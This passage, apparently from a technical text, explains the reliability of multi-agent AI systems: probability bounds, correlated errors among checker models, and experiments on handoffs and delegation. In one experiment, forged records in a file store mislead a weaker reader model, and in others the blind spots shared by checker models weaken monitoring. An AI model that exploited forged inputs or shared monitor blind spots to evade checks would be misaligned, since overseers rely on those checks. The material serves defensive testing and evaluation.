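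In *Interconnection of Stochastic Systems*, Willems also asks whether one can recover such a description from data. He points out that data always come from a system together with its environment. If economists record prices and sales only when supply equals demand, their figures reflect both buyers and sellers. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, Willems proves that such data leave the system's deterministic law completely undetermined unless one also knows something about the environment. The two models with a 99% score are a simple example of this problem. Testers of AI components are better off than the economists because they can choose the documents themselves and record which ones have been tampered with.

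### Constrained and conditional probability

Suppose the office uses a detector that correctly labels 99% of clean documents and 80% of tampered documents. The event "the label is correct" then has no probability by itself, because its probability depends on the proportion of documents that are tampered with. Willems' *Constrained Probability* treats a mathematically identical case, a communication channel that transmits two symbols with different error rates. The solution is to add a hidden variable that records how the detector would label each kind of document.

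| What the detector would do | Probability |
|---|---|
| Label both kinds "clean" | 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198 |
| Label both kinds correctly | 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792 |
| Label both kinds wrongly | 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 |
| Label both kinds "tampered" | 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 |

Probabilities apply to the hidden variable but not to the kind of document. Connecting the detector to a partner that sends only tampered documents is what Willems calls constraining the system. The label is then "tampered" in the second and fourth rows, so its probability is 0.792 + 0.008 = 0.80, as it should be. Projecting out the hidden variable before constraining would leave no events with useful probabilities, so the projection has to come last, as it does with sets of trajectories.

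Constraining looks like ordinary conditional probability, but Willems stresses that they are different. Let S be the set of outcomes that we restrict attention to, and let A be an event. Then

constrained probability of A ∩ S = Pr(A), and conditional probability of A given S = Pr(A ∩ S)/Pr(S).

Conditioning requires S to have a probability, so constraining is useful when S has none. Constraining gives an unambiguous result only if any two events with the same overlap with S have the same probability.

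The noisy 10-ohm resistor shows how the conditional and constrained answers can differ. Suppose an engineer tests it with a source that fixes the current at 1 ampere. The voltage is usually near 10 volts, but noise occasionally pushes it to 12. The conditional answer is the current in the 12-volt readings, which is still 1 ampere. If the engineer connects a 12-volt battery instead, the current averages 1.2 amperes, which is the constrained answer.

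Developers can make the same mistake with logs. Suppose the purchasing assistant asks for a second copy of an invoice only when it has trouble with the first. Runs with two copies will then have a low success rate in the logs. The assistant could still do well if a supplier sent every invoice twice, because most of those invoices would be easy. To predict how it would do, the office needs the constrained rate, which it can measure by trying the new arrangement, rather than the conditional rate from the logs.

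### Connection multiplies probabilities

To connect two random systems, Willems first requires them to be complementary. This means that if A₁ is an event of the first system and A₂ an event of the second, the overlap A₁ ∩ A₂ determines the product of their probabilities. The connected system then has

Pr(A₁ ∩ A₂) = Pr₁(A₁) × Pr₂(A₂).

For a noisy resistor connected to a noisy voltage source, Willems' rule gives both the voltage and the current an ordinary probability distribution. Stein and Samuelson prove that, for linear systems with normal noise, the rule gives the same probabilities as the usual method of feeding one system's output into the next.

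The product rule assumes that the two systems are independent, and Willems writes this assumption into the definition. The assumption is reasonable for thermal noise in two separate devices, but much less so for two language models, especially if they share a base model, like the writer and the reviewer with the same hidden flaw.

Willems also gives a method for connecting dependent systems, but it requires their joint probabilities, which cannot be found by testing the components separately. If one of the systems is deterministic, the two are automatically independent. A gate written in ordinary code therefore requires no assumption about how its errors relate to the model's, as long as the code works.

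### The arithmetic without independence

Suppose a task passes through four stages, and each succeeds on 75% of tasks. If the stages are independent, all four succeed with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. Without independence, the probability can be anything from 0 to 0.75. It is 0 if each stage fails on a different 25% of tasks, and 0.75 if all four fail on the same 25%.

For m stages with success probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the general limits are

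max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ Pr(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The lower bound holds because the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the failure probabilities. Neither bound can be improved without further information.

The lower bound is useless for the four stages at 0.75 but very good for reliable ones. Four stages at 0.99 all succeed with probability at least 0.96, compared with 0.961 if they are independent. The bound also applies to contracts. If the reader breaks its contract on at most 1% of the office's documents and the model breaks its own on at most 2%, both keep their contracts on at least 97% of the documents, however their failures are related. The developers have to measure both rates on the office's mix of documents.

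Independence matters much more when one component is meant to catch another's errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If they are independent, both miss the same error with probability 1%. If they have the same blind spot, it is 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the cases in between with the correlation ρ between the misses:

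Pr(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are now the rates at which the checkers miss errors. With both at 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.3 therefore raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 3.7%.

Dependence between failures can make a system more or less reliable, depending on how its components are combined. If failures tend to coincide, a chain that needs every stage to work succeeds more often than the product of the stages' success probabilities, because the failures fall on fewer tasks. A pair of checkers does worse than it would if their failures were independent, because when one misses an error, the other is more likely to miss it too.

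### An experiment with 18,000 missions

In their original contract framework, Bhardwaj and colleagues multiplied the success rates of agents that hand work to each other. This assumes that, once the handoff is correct, the second agent's chance of success does not depend on whether the first kept its contract. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (August 2026), they tested this assumption and found that it fails badly.

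Each mission was a retail or financial task, such as calculating an order, applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, in which one agent handed its work to another. Ordinary code scored the results, so no language model's judgement affected the scores. The first agent always ran on mistral-small-24b. The second ran on the same model in 6,000 missions, on another model from the same vendor in 6,000, and on a model from a different vendor in the remaining 6,000. Bhardwaj and colleagues registered their hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the results.

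| Second agent's model | Both failed | Only first failed | Only second failed | Neither failed | Joint failures among missions with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90.0% |
| Same vendor (ministral-8b) | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 73.6% |
| Different vendor (gemma-3-12b-it) | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79.4% |

With the same model in both roles, the first agent failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. Independent agents with these rates would both fail on 14.6% of missions, but these agents both failed on 36.3%. They both succeeded on 59.7%, compared with 38.1% under independence. Multiplying the individual rates therefore underestimates how often the chain succeeds, which requires both agents to succeed, and greatly overestimates how often at least one agent succeeds.

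The same-vendor model, ministral-8b, is weaker and often fails alone. This lowers its percentage in the last column of the table and makes joint failure look misleadingly more common with a different vendor than with the same one. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio is 1 if the failures are independent. It was about 784 for the same model, 131 for the other model from the same vendor and 107 for the model from a different vendor.

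Changing the model thus weakened the association considerably, as it did in two other arrangements, one with two parallel agents and one with three workers. Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that changing the vendor as well would weaken it further, but they found no consistent effect and report a null result. They tried only one model for each condition, so the result does not show that vendors never matter.

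In a handoff, the second agent may fail because it received bad work. But this can't fully explain why agents fail together, since agents in the other two arrangements also tended to do so without seeing each other's output. Some missions are probably also harder for any model, which would help explain why the ratio was so high even for models from different vendors. Either cause makes the second agent less reliable as a backup.

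All three models are mid-sized and failed on more than a third of the missions, so the figures may not apply to stronger models. In a smaller run, Bhardwaj and colleagues used Grok 4.5 as the first agent and kept mistral-small-24b as the second. The first agent failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions, but the second failed on all 33 as well. The first agent again handed its work to the second, so bad work from the first may explain much of the overlap.

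### Other measurements of shared errors

The same pattern appears when models answer separately and so cannot pass on their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which.

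*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation would arise with any forecasters, because an event that nobody could foresee pushes all their errors in the same direction. Still, the models come from different companies, so a buyer might have expected their errors to be less correlated.

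A vendor's name is also a poor guide to how a model was made. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and a Writer model that chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them. It also finds that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. If this continues, better models will miss fewer errors, but those they miss will be harder for another model to catch.

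Gorbett and colleagues tested whether it helps to pair models from different families. They measured how often pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models accept the same false claim. In their main comparison, they used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But they jointly accepted only slightly fewer false claims (8.9% against 9.8%), and with another type of classifier they jointly accepted slightly more.

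The correlation formula explains why the benefit is so small. For two checkers that each miss 10% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one checker with one that misses only 5% reduces them to 2.9%. An office that can make only one improvement may therefore do better with a more accurate checker than with one whose misses are less correlated with the other's.

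These measurements require knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that does not. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In tests on the models' own answers, corrected for a tendency to say yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors. The check therefore gives only a minimum number of shared errors, and a low count does not show that two checkers are independent.

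### A certificate that allows for any dependence

Developers can infer very little about how often four stages succeed together from separate success rates of 0.75, but they can learn more by running the components on the same tasks and recording which ones succeed together. Suppose three components each succeed on 60% of tasks, and every pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The separate rates alone give a lower bound of zero for all three succeeding together. The pairwise rates raise that bound to 33%. The 60% of tasks where the first component succeeds include the 46.5% where the second also succeeds and the 46.5% where the third does, so all three must succeed on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of tasks.

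Bhardwaj and colleagues automate this reasoning with a linear program, a standard method for finding the lowest or highest value of a quantity under linear constraints. Four components have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and the unknowns are the probabilities of these patterns. These probabilities cannot be negative, must add up to 1, and must match the measured rates. The program finds the lowest possible probability that all four components succeed.

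Measured rates are estimates, so the certificate uses a confidence interval for each one. The intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least 95%, every interval contains its true rate. The certified floor is the lowest value consistent with these intervals. It is valid with 95% confidence however the components' failures are related, provided that the missions are independent draws from the same mix.

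They applied this to four agents with the same model on 717 missions. Using the four individual success rates and the six rates for pairs, the certified floor on the rate at which all four succeed was 24.55%. Adding the four rates for groups of three raised it to 41.16%. All four agents actually succeeded on 53.3% of the missions. If the fourteen measured rates were exact, they would put this figure between 52.7% and 53.4%, so nearly all of the gap between the higher floor and the observed rate comes from the allowance for sampling error.

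Developers who can run all the components together don't need the linear program. They can count how often everything succeeds and calculate a confidence bound from that count, which would be about 0.50 for these 717 missions. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend this simpler bound when it is available. Their program is useful when a team has tested smaller groups of components but not the whole system, but it becomes impractical for large systems because 50 components have more than a quadrillion patterns.

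Another option is to fit a statistical model of the dependence and calculate the missing probability from it, but this can fail without warning. For the three components at 60%, a common model based on the normal distribution gives a 39.2% chance that all succeed, though the measured rates are also consistent with 33.0%. In simulations where the true chance was 33.0%, the fitted model's nominal 95% lower bound was valid in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in only 1% with 2,000, because the additional data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

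Bhardwaj and colleagues state that a certificate applies only to the mix of missions, model versions and arrangement of components for which they measured it. If the share of tampered documents rises from 1% to 30%, or the provider updates one of the models, the office has to measure the rates again.

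## Testing the assembled system

The gate's 100-dollar limit holds in every product that contains the gate, by the preservation theorem. For most other guarantees, developers have to test the assembled product. They must do so when they do not know a component's open behaviour, as with any language model, or when a guarantee concerns several components and no budget or contract divides it among them. They must also test when connecting a component changes it, as when a team rewrites the model's instructions to suit the scaffold.

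A test of the whole assistant can reveal a failure without revealing which component or link caused it. Developers need to know the cause to repair the assistant.

### Finding out whether the connection is responsible

Suppose that in one test, with a slow bank, the purchasing assistant pays an 80-dollar invoice twice. The developers could investigate as follows:

1. They run each component alone on the inputs it received in the failed test. The model proposes 80 dollars once, and the payment tool makes one payment per request.
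2. They run the whole assistant on the same invoice many times, because the model's replies vary. It pays twice in most runs.
3. They replace one component or link at a time and keep everything else fixed. With a script in place of the model that always proposes 80 dollars, the assistant still pays twice, so the model is not the cause.
4. They cut the link through which the scaffold resends a request after a timeout. The assistant now pays once, so they attribute the failure to the interaction between the scaffold and the tool.

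The system must still be able to do its task after the cut. Disconnecting the payment tool would also end the double payments, but only because the assistant could no longer pay anyone. A failure can have two causes, each sufficient on its own. If the tool resends slow requests to the bank as well, cutting only the scaffold's link won't stop the double payments, and the developers have to cut both links to find the problem.

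In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on the security of systems with several language-model agents. They use a similar comparison to decide what role interaction plays in a failure.

| Kind of failure | What happens without the interaction |
|---|---|
| Inherited | It remains largely unchanged |
| Amplified | It can still happen, but it is less likely or does less harm |
| Induced by composition | It disappears |
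| Structurally multi-agent | The question makes no sense, because the failure is about a relation between agents, as with collusion |

A tester looking for collusion has to keep the agents connected and vary the relation between them, for instance by changing what they can say to each other.

Few researchers make these comparisons. Of the 44 evaluations Yang and colleagues examined, 21 concerned failures for which a single agent could have served as a comparison, but only six of those 21 included one. An overlapping group of 36 needed a comparison that varied the relation between agents, and 12 included one. Evaluations without the relevant comparison may well have found real failures, but they do not show that interaction between agents caused them.

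A log can show that the reader received a false invoice, the model then stored a note and the tool then paid, without showing that any of these events depended on another. Twenty of the 44 evaluations recorded full logs, and only one of those reported an explicit dependency graph. Developers also have to decide what counts as one failure. A rate of 60% per message is different from a rate of 60% per run, but Yang and colleagues found that evaluations report both as the "attack success rate".

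Published safety scores are a poor substitute for running each component alone. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and would average 0.25 for four random ones. The benchmarks cover different risks, such as obeying harmful requests and following instructions hidden in data, so the rankings need not contradict each other. But an office worried about tampered invoices learns little from a model's score for refusing harmful requests.

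### Delegating the reading to a weaker model

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can pass part of a task to a second model, often a cheaper one. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested how this affects their resistance to false information. They wrote 180 questions about fictional facts, each with two possible answers, and put a genuine record with the correct answer in a store of files. They also added forged records that supported the wrong answer. Each forgery had two signs that a careful reader could notice. One was that it lacked a reference line found in every genuine record.

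Wang and Mannby counted a revision as harmful when a system answered correctly without the forgery but gave the forged answer with it. The main model, or orchestrator, either searched the files itself or delegated the search to a weaker model, the reader. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the reader was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6-sol and the reader was GPT-5.6-terra. Wang and Mannby also wrote a 200-line reference program and ran it with several pairs of models.

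| System and forgery | Orchestrator reads alone | Delegates to a model of the same tier | Weaker model reads alone | Delegates to the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one forged note | 1/180 | 0/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1/180 | 0/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 |
| Codex, one forged note | 0/180 | 1/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 |
| Reference program, repeated false claim | 0/540 | 11/540 | not run | 553/900 |

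This design follows most of the procedure above. Harmful revisions almost disappear when the orchestrator reads the files itself, which cuts the link to the weaker model, or when the link stays but a stronger reader replaces the weaker one. With delegation but no forged record, neither product made an error in 180 runs. The failure therefore requires both a forged record and a weaker reader.

Whether interaction causes the failure depends on which component the system is compared with. The connected system does much worse than the orchestrator, which erred once in 180 runs, but no worse than the weaker reader. Someone who had tested that reader would therefore say the system inherited the failure.

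The preservation theorem does not apply to the orchestrator's good result because the first requirement, that the guarantee hold for every input, fails. Wang and Mannby first tested the orchestrator on the records, but after delegation it received another model's report about them. (One run in 180 also broke the guarantee in the original test, so strictly speaking there was only a low violation rate to preserve.) In Claude Code, they enforced delegation by removing the orchestrator's file tools. If those tools count as part of the component, connecting the orchestrator also changed it, and the second requirement fails too.

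The reports explain part of the loss. In the test with five forged documents, an orchestrator that opened the forged file remarked on the missing reference line in all 180 runs, but the weaker reader's report mentioned it in only 96 of 180. The final answer was wrong in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left out this warning and in 21 of the 96 where it was included. The orchestrator was therefore partly at fault, since it accepted the false claim in those 21 runs despite the warning. The link between warnings and correct answers is only a correlation, because the warnings were not randomly assigned to reports.

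The title's claim that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent fits the failure rates with one forged note better than those with five documents. With one note, the connected systems failed about as often as the weaker reader or somewhat less. With five documents, the weaker reader failed 136 times and the system 75 times, so the orchestrator prevented many errors. The system and the weaker reader also tended to fail on different questions. Of the 22 questions that Haiku alone got wrong with the single note, the system got five wrong. Some of this difference is chance, since repeated runs on the same question disagreed 13.0% of the time.

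Delegation made little difference for some forgeries because the orchestrator was already failing on them without it. On one, Codex gave the forged answer in 172 of 180 runs without delegating and in all 180 when it delegated. The attack did not carry over to a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a quick search.

In a simulated version, Wang and Mannby had a worker model write a report for a second model, which gave the final answer without seeing the original record. The five models they tried in the second role made no errors in 780 runs with an honest worker. When an attacker had misled the worker, these models answered wrongly in 94.7% to 98.0% of runs. When they could also see the original record, they again made no errors in 780 runs, although the workers were as misled as before.

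This suggests a simple change to the purchasing assistant. The model that proposes the payment could receive the original invoice along with the reader's summary. It would then need to resist tampered invoices itself, which Opus 5 could do in these tests but a weaker model might not. A warning may help too. In a small test in a real coding product, harmful revisions fell from 15 in 40 runs to 3 when the reader had to quote the original record, and to 1 when a check relied only on a warning that the files might be unreliable. There were too few runs to tell whether one defence works better than the other.

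### Changing the order of the agents

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, kept the agents the same and changed how they were connected. They generated 5,760 loan applications from every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents assessed each application: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. All four used the same language model with different instructions. In the sequential arrangement, which has 24 possible orders, each agent saw the application and all earlier opinions, and the last agent decided.

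| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 points |

Bajaj and colleagues call this ordering instability. The approval rate was lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. The figures in this table come from the appendix. The main text gives narrower ranges for the two Llama models, but even these are far too large to be sampling noise, which is about one percentage point for 5,760 applications.

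They also report information cascades, in which later agents follow an earlier judgement whether or not it is correct. Agents using the smallest model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With the larger models, agreement exceeded 99.9% and agents corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The first opinion must have influenced the others, because the order changed the approval rate by more than 20 points. Agreement alone would be weak evidence of this, since four copies of a good model might independently reach the same decision whatever the order.

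In a parallel arrangement, four agents judged each application separately and a fifth, the judge, combined their opinions. With the smallest model, this system approved 98.3% of all applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Differences between demographic groups were small because the system approved nearly everyone. Bajaj and colleagues call this functional collapse. Similarly, a gate that blocks every payment satisfies the spending limit but is no use to the office. With the 70B model, the system did not collapse. It approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

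The theorem does not apply to guarantees about an approval rate or a gap between groups, because these depend on many runs together. None of its requirements therefore failed here. The theorem can apply to a guarantee about every individual run. For example, if the last agent never approved a loan above a certain size, whatever the application and the earlier opinions contained, that would hold in all 24 orders.

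### Does topology matter more than alignment?

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety and fairness depend on interaction topology, meaning who sees whose output and in what order, and "not on model scale or alignment". Their experiments support only part of this, by showing that topology can change the outcome a great deal while the agents stay the same. The experiments never compared a better-aligned model with a worse-aligned one, so they cannot show whether topology or alignment matters more.

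They did vary the size of the model. The effect of the order fell from 59 points with the 3B model to about 22 with the larger ones, and functional collapse occurred only with the smallest model. The evidence for their claim that larger models make these problems worse therefore comes mainly from the cascades.

Wang and Mannby did the opposite, keeping the connection fixed and changing the component. In their reference program, Claude Opus 4.6 made 4 harmful revisions in 180 runs when the reader was another copy of itself. With three weaker models as readers, it made 98, 118 and 148. These readers differed in capability and perhaps in other ways, so this is not a test of alignment either. It does show that the choice of component can matter substantially when the topology is fixed. An experiment to rank the effects of component and connection would have to vary both, preferably with current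 models, since the ones in the loan experiment date from 2024.

The loan experiment also doesn't show which approval rate is right. Yang and colleagues count a change in behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a stated requirement. A lender could require that an application get the same decision in every order. It could then test this directly, or fix one order in the scaffold's code and test only that order.

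### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose the developers run the assembled assistant 300 times without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.01, so with 95% confidence the rate is at most about 1%. An office with 1,000 documents a year could still have ten failures a year. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the developers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Wang and Mannby use a slightly more cautious interval, which gives an upper bound of 2.0% after 180 runs without a failure and 0.47% after 780.

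These bounds hold only for the mix of documents in the test, so a bound based on 3,000 successes on ordinary invoices does not apply to deliberate attacks.

The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty subsets, and developers might connect each subset in several ways. Running 300 tests on each subset would take 306,900 runs. At the average of 27 cents per run that Wang and Mannby paid with a file store, this would cost more than $80,000 and still establish only the 1% bound for each subset. A team that wants to know whether its own product works can skip most of these subsets and test the full assembly. Testing smaller subsets is useful for locating a failure after it has appeared.

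Developers cannot test every case, so they have to choose their tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends starting in an isolated environment with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more as trust in the controls grows. The tests should run over many rounds of interaction, because some failures take time to develop. The report also recommends deliberately causing faults where components meet, such as delayed responses, malformed messages and contradictory tool outputs. Testers can then observe whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

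Each fault that the test harness injects adds trajectories that the product's surroundings might produce but ordinary tests would leave out. A test that delayed the bank's answer would have exposed the assistant's double payment before any supplier received one.

Even a good set of tests can lose its value as the system runs, because agents adapt to each other and to their shared environment, and the agents and the links between them may change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a wide gap between the simplified simulations that developers can feasibly run and the conditions of deployment, and calls for new standards for such tests.

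### Retesting after a change

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that developers of systems such as autonomous cars and drones can often replace a component without rechecking the whole system. If the new component satisfies the same contract towards its neighbours and preserves the meaning of the data it passes on, the team needs to check only that component. If the meaning changes, several downstream guarantees may fail. The paper is a research agenda and does not measure how much work this approach would save.

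In the weaker-delegate experiment, replacing Opus with Haiku raised harmful revisions from 0 to 20 in 180 runs. Both models can fill the same role in Claude Code and return the same kind of report, so a contract that covered only the report's format would have allowed the swap. The contract would also have to require the report to mention signs of forgery, and the developers would have to test whether the new model does so.

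For the purchasing assistant, the theory from the earlier sections leads to roughly the following division.

| Change | What still holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | limits that the gate enforces | the model's contract, how often it fails together with other models, and the assembly |
| Rewritten instructions for the model | limits that the gate enforces | the same as for a new version, since either can change which replies are possible |
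| Updated payment tool | the gate's limit on the requests it passes on | the tool's contract, any description of the tool that the gate relies on, and how the model uses the tool if its interface has changed |
| New link or new order of components | guarantees on each component's open behaviour | whether anything can now bypass the gate, and the assembly |
| Different mix of documents | guarantees about every run | all failure rates |

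A short retest will detect only large changes. If an update doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the expected number of failures in 300 runs rises from three to six, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. The developers can improve the comparison by running both versions on the same documents, and they should keep the old version until the comparison is finished.

### What guidance asks of developers and deployers

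International expert guidance from July 2026 divides this work between the developers and deployers of agents. Under the guidance, developers should set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share context, and work out in advance how errors could spread, accumulate, or occur together because agents share a model or a tool. Deployers should stay within the developers' limits and test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even if every agent has passed its own evaluation. They should also decide beforehand how much autonomy to grant and under what conditions to expand or restrict it.

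Under the guidance, outside evaluators should independently check these criteria in realistic, changing environments. It treats some work as shared, such as testing across products that rely on the same models or infrastructure. Companies may find this hard to arrange, because testing how their proprietary agents interact can require them to reveal commercially sensitive details to each other. The guidance is voluntary, and its advice on systems with several agents is less mature than its advice on matters such as permissions.

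*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, adds that the people who supervise agents need testing too. An organisation can insert known errors into approval requests and count how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload. In the office, this might mean slipping a few false invoices into the week's approvals.

The same report describes a practical obstacle to approving such systems. Conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities before deployment, and nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent. Organisations therefore usually restrict what the agent may do until an assessor can evaluate it. The office's rule of paying only what it ordered, to the account on file, is one such restriction, and it excludes many useful tasks.
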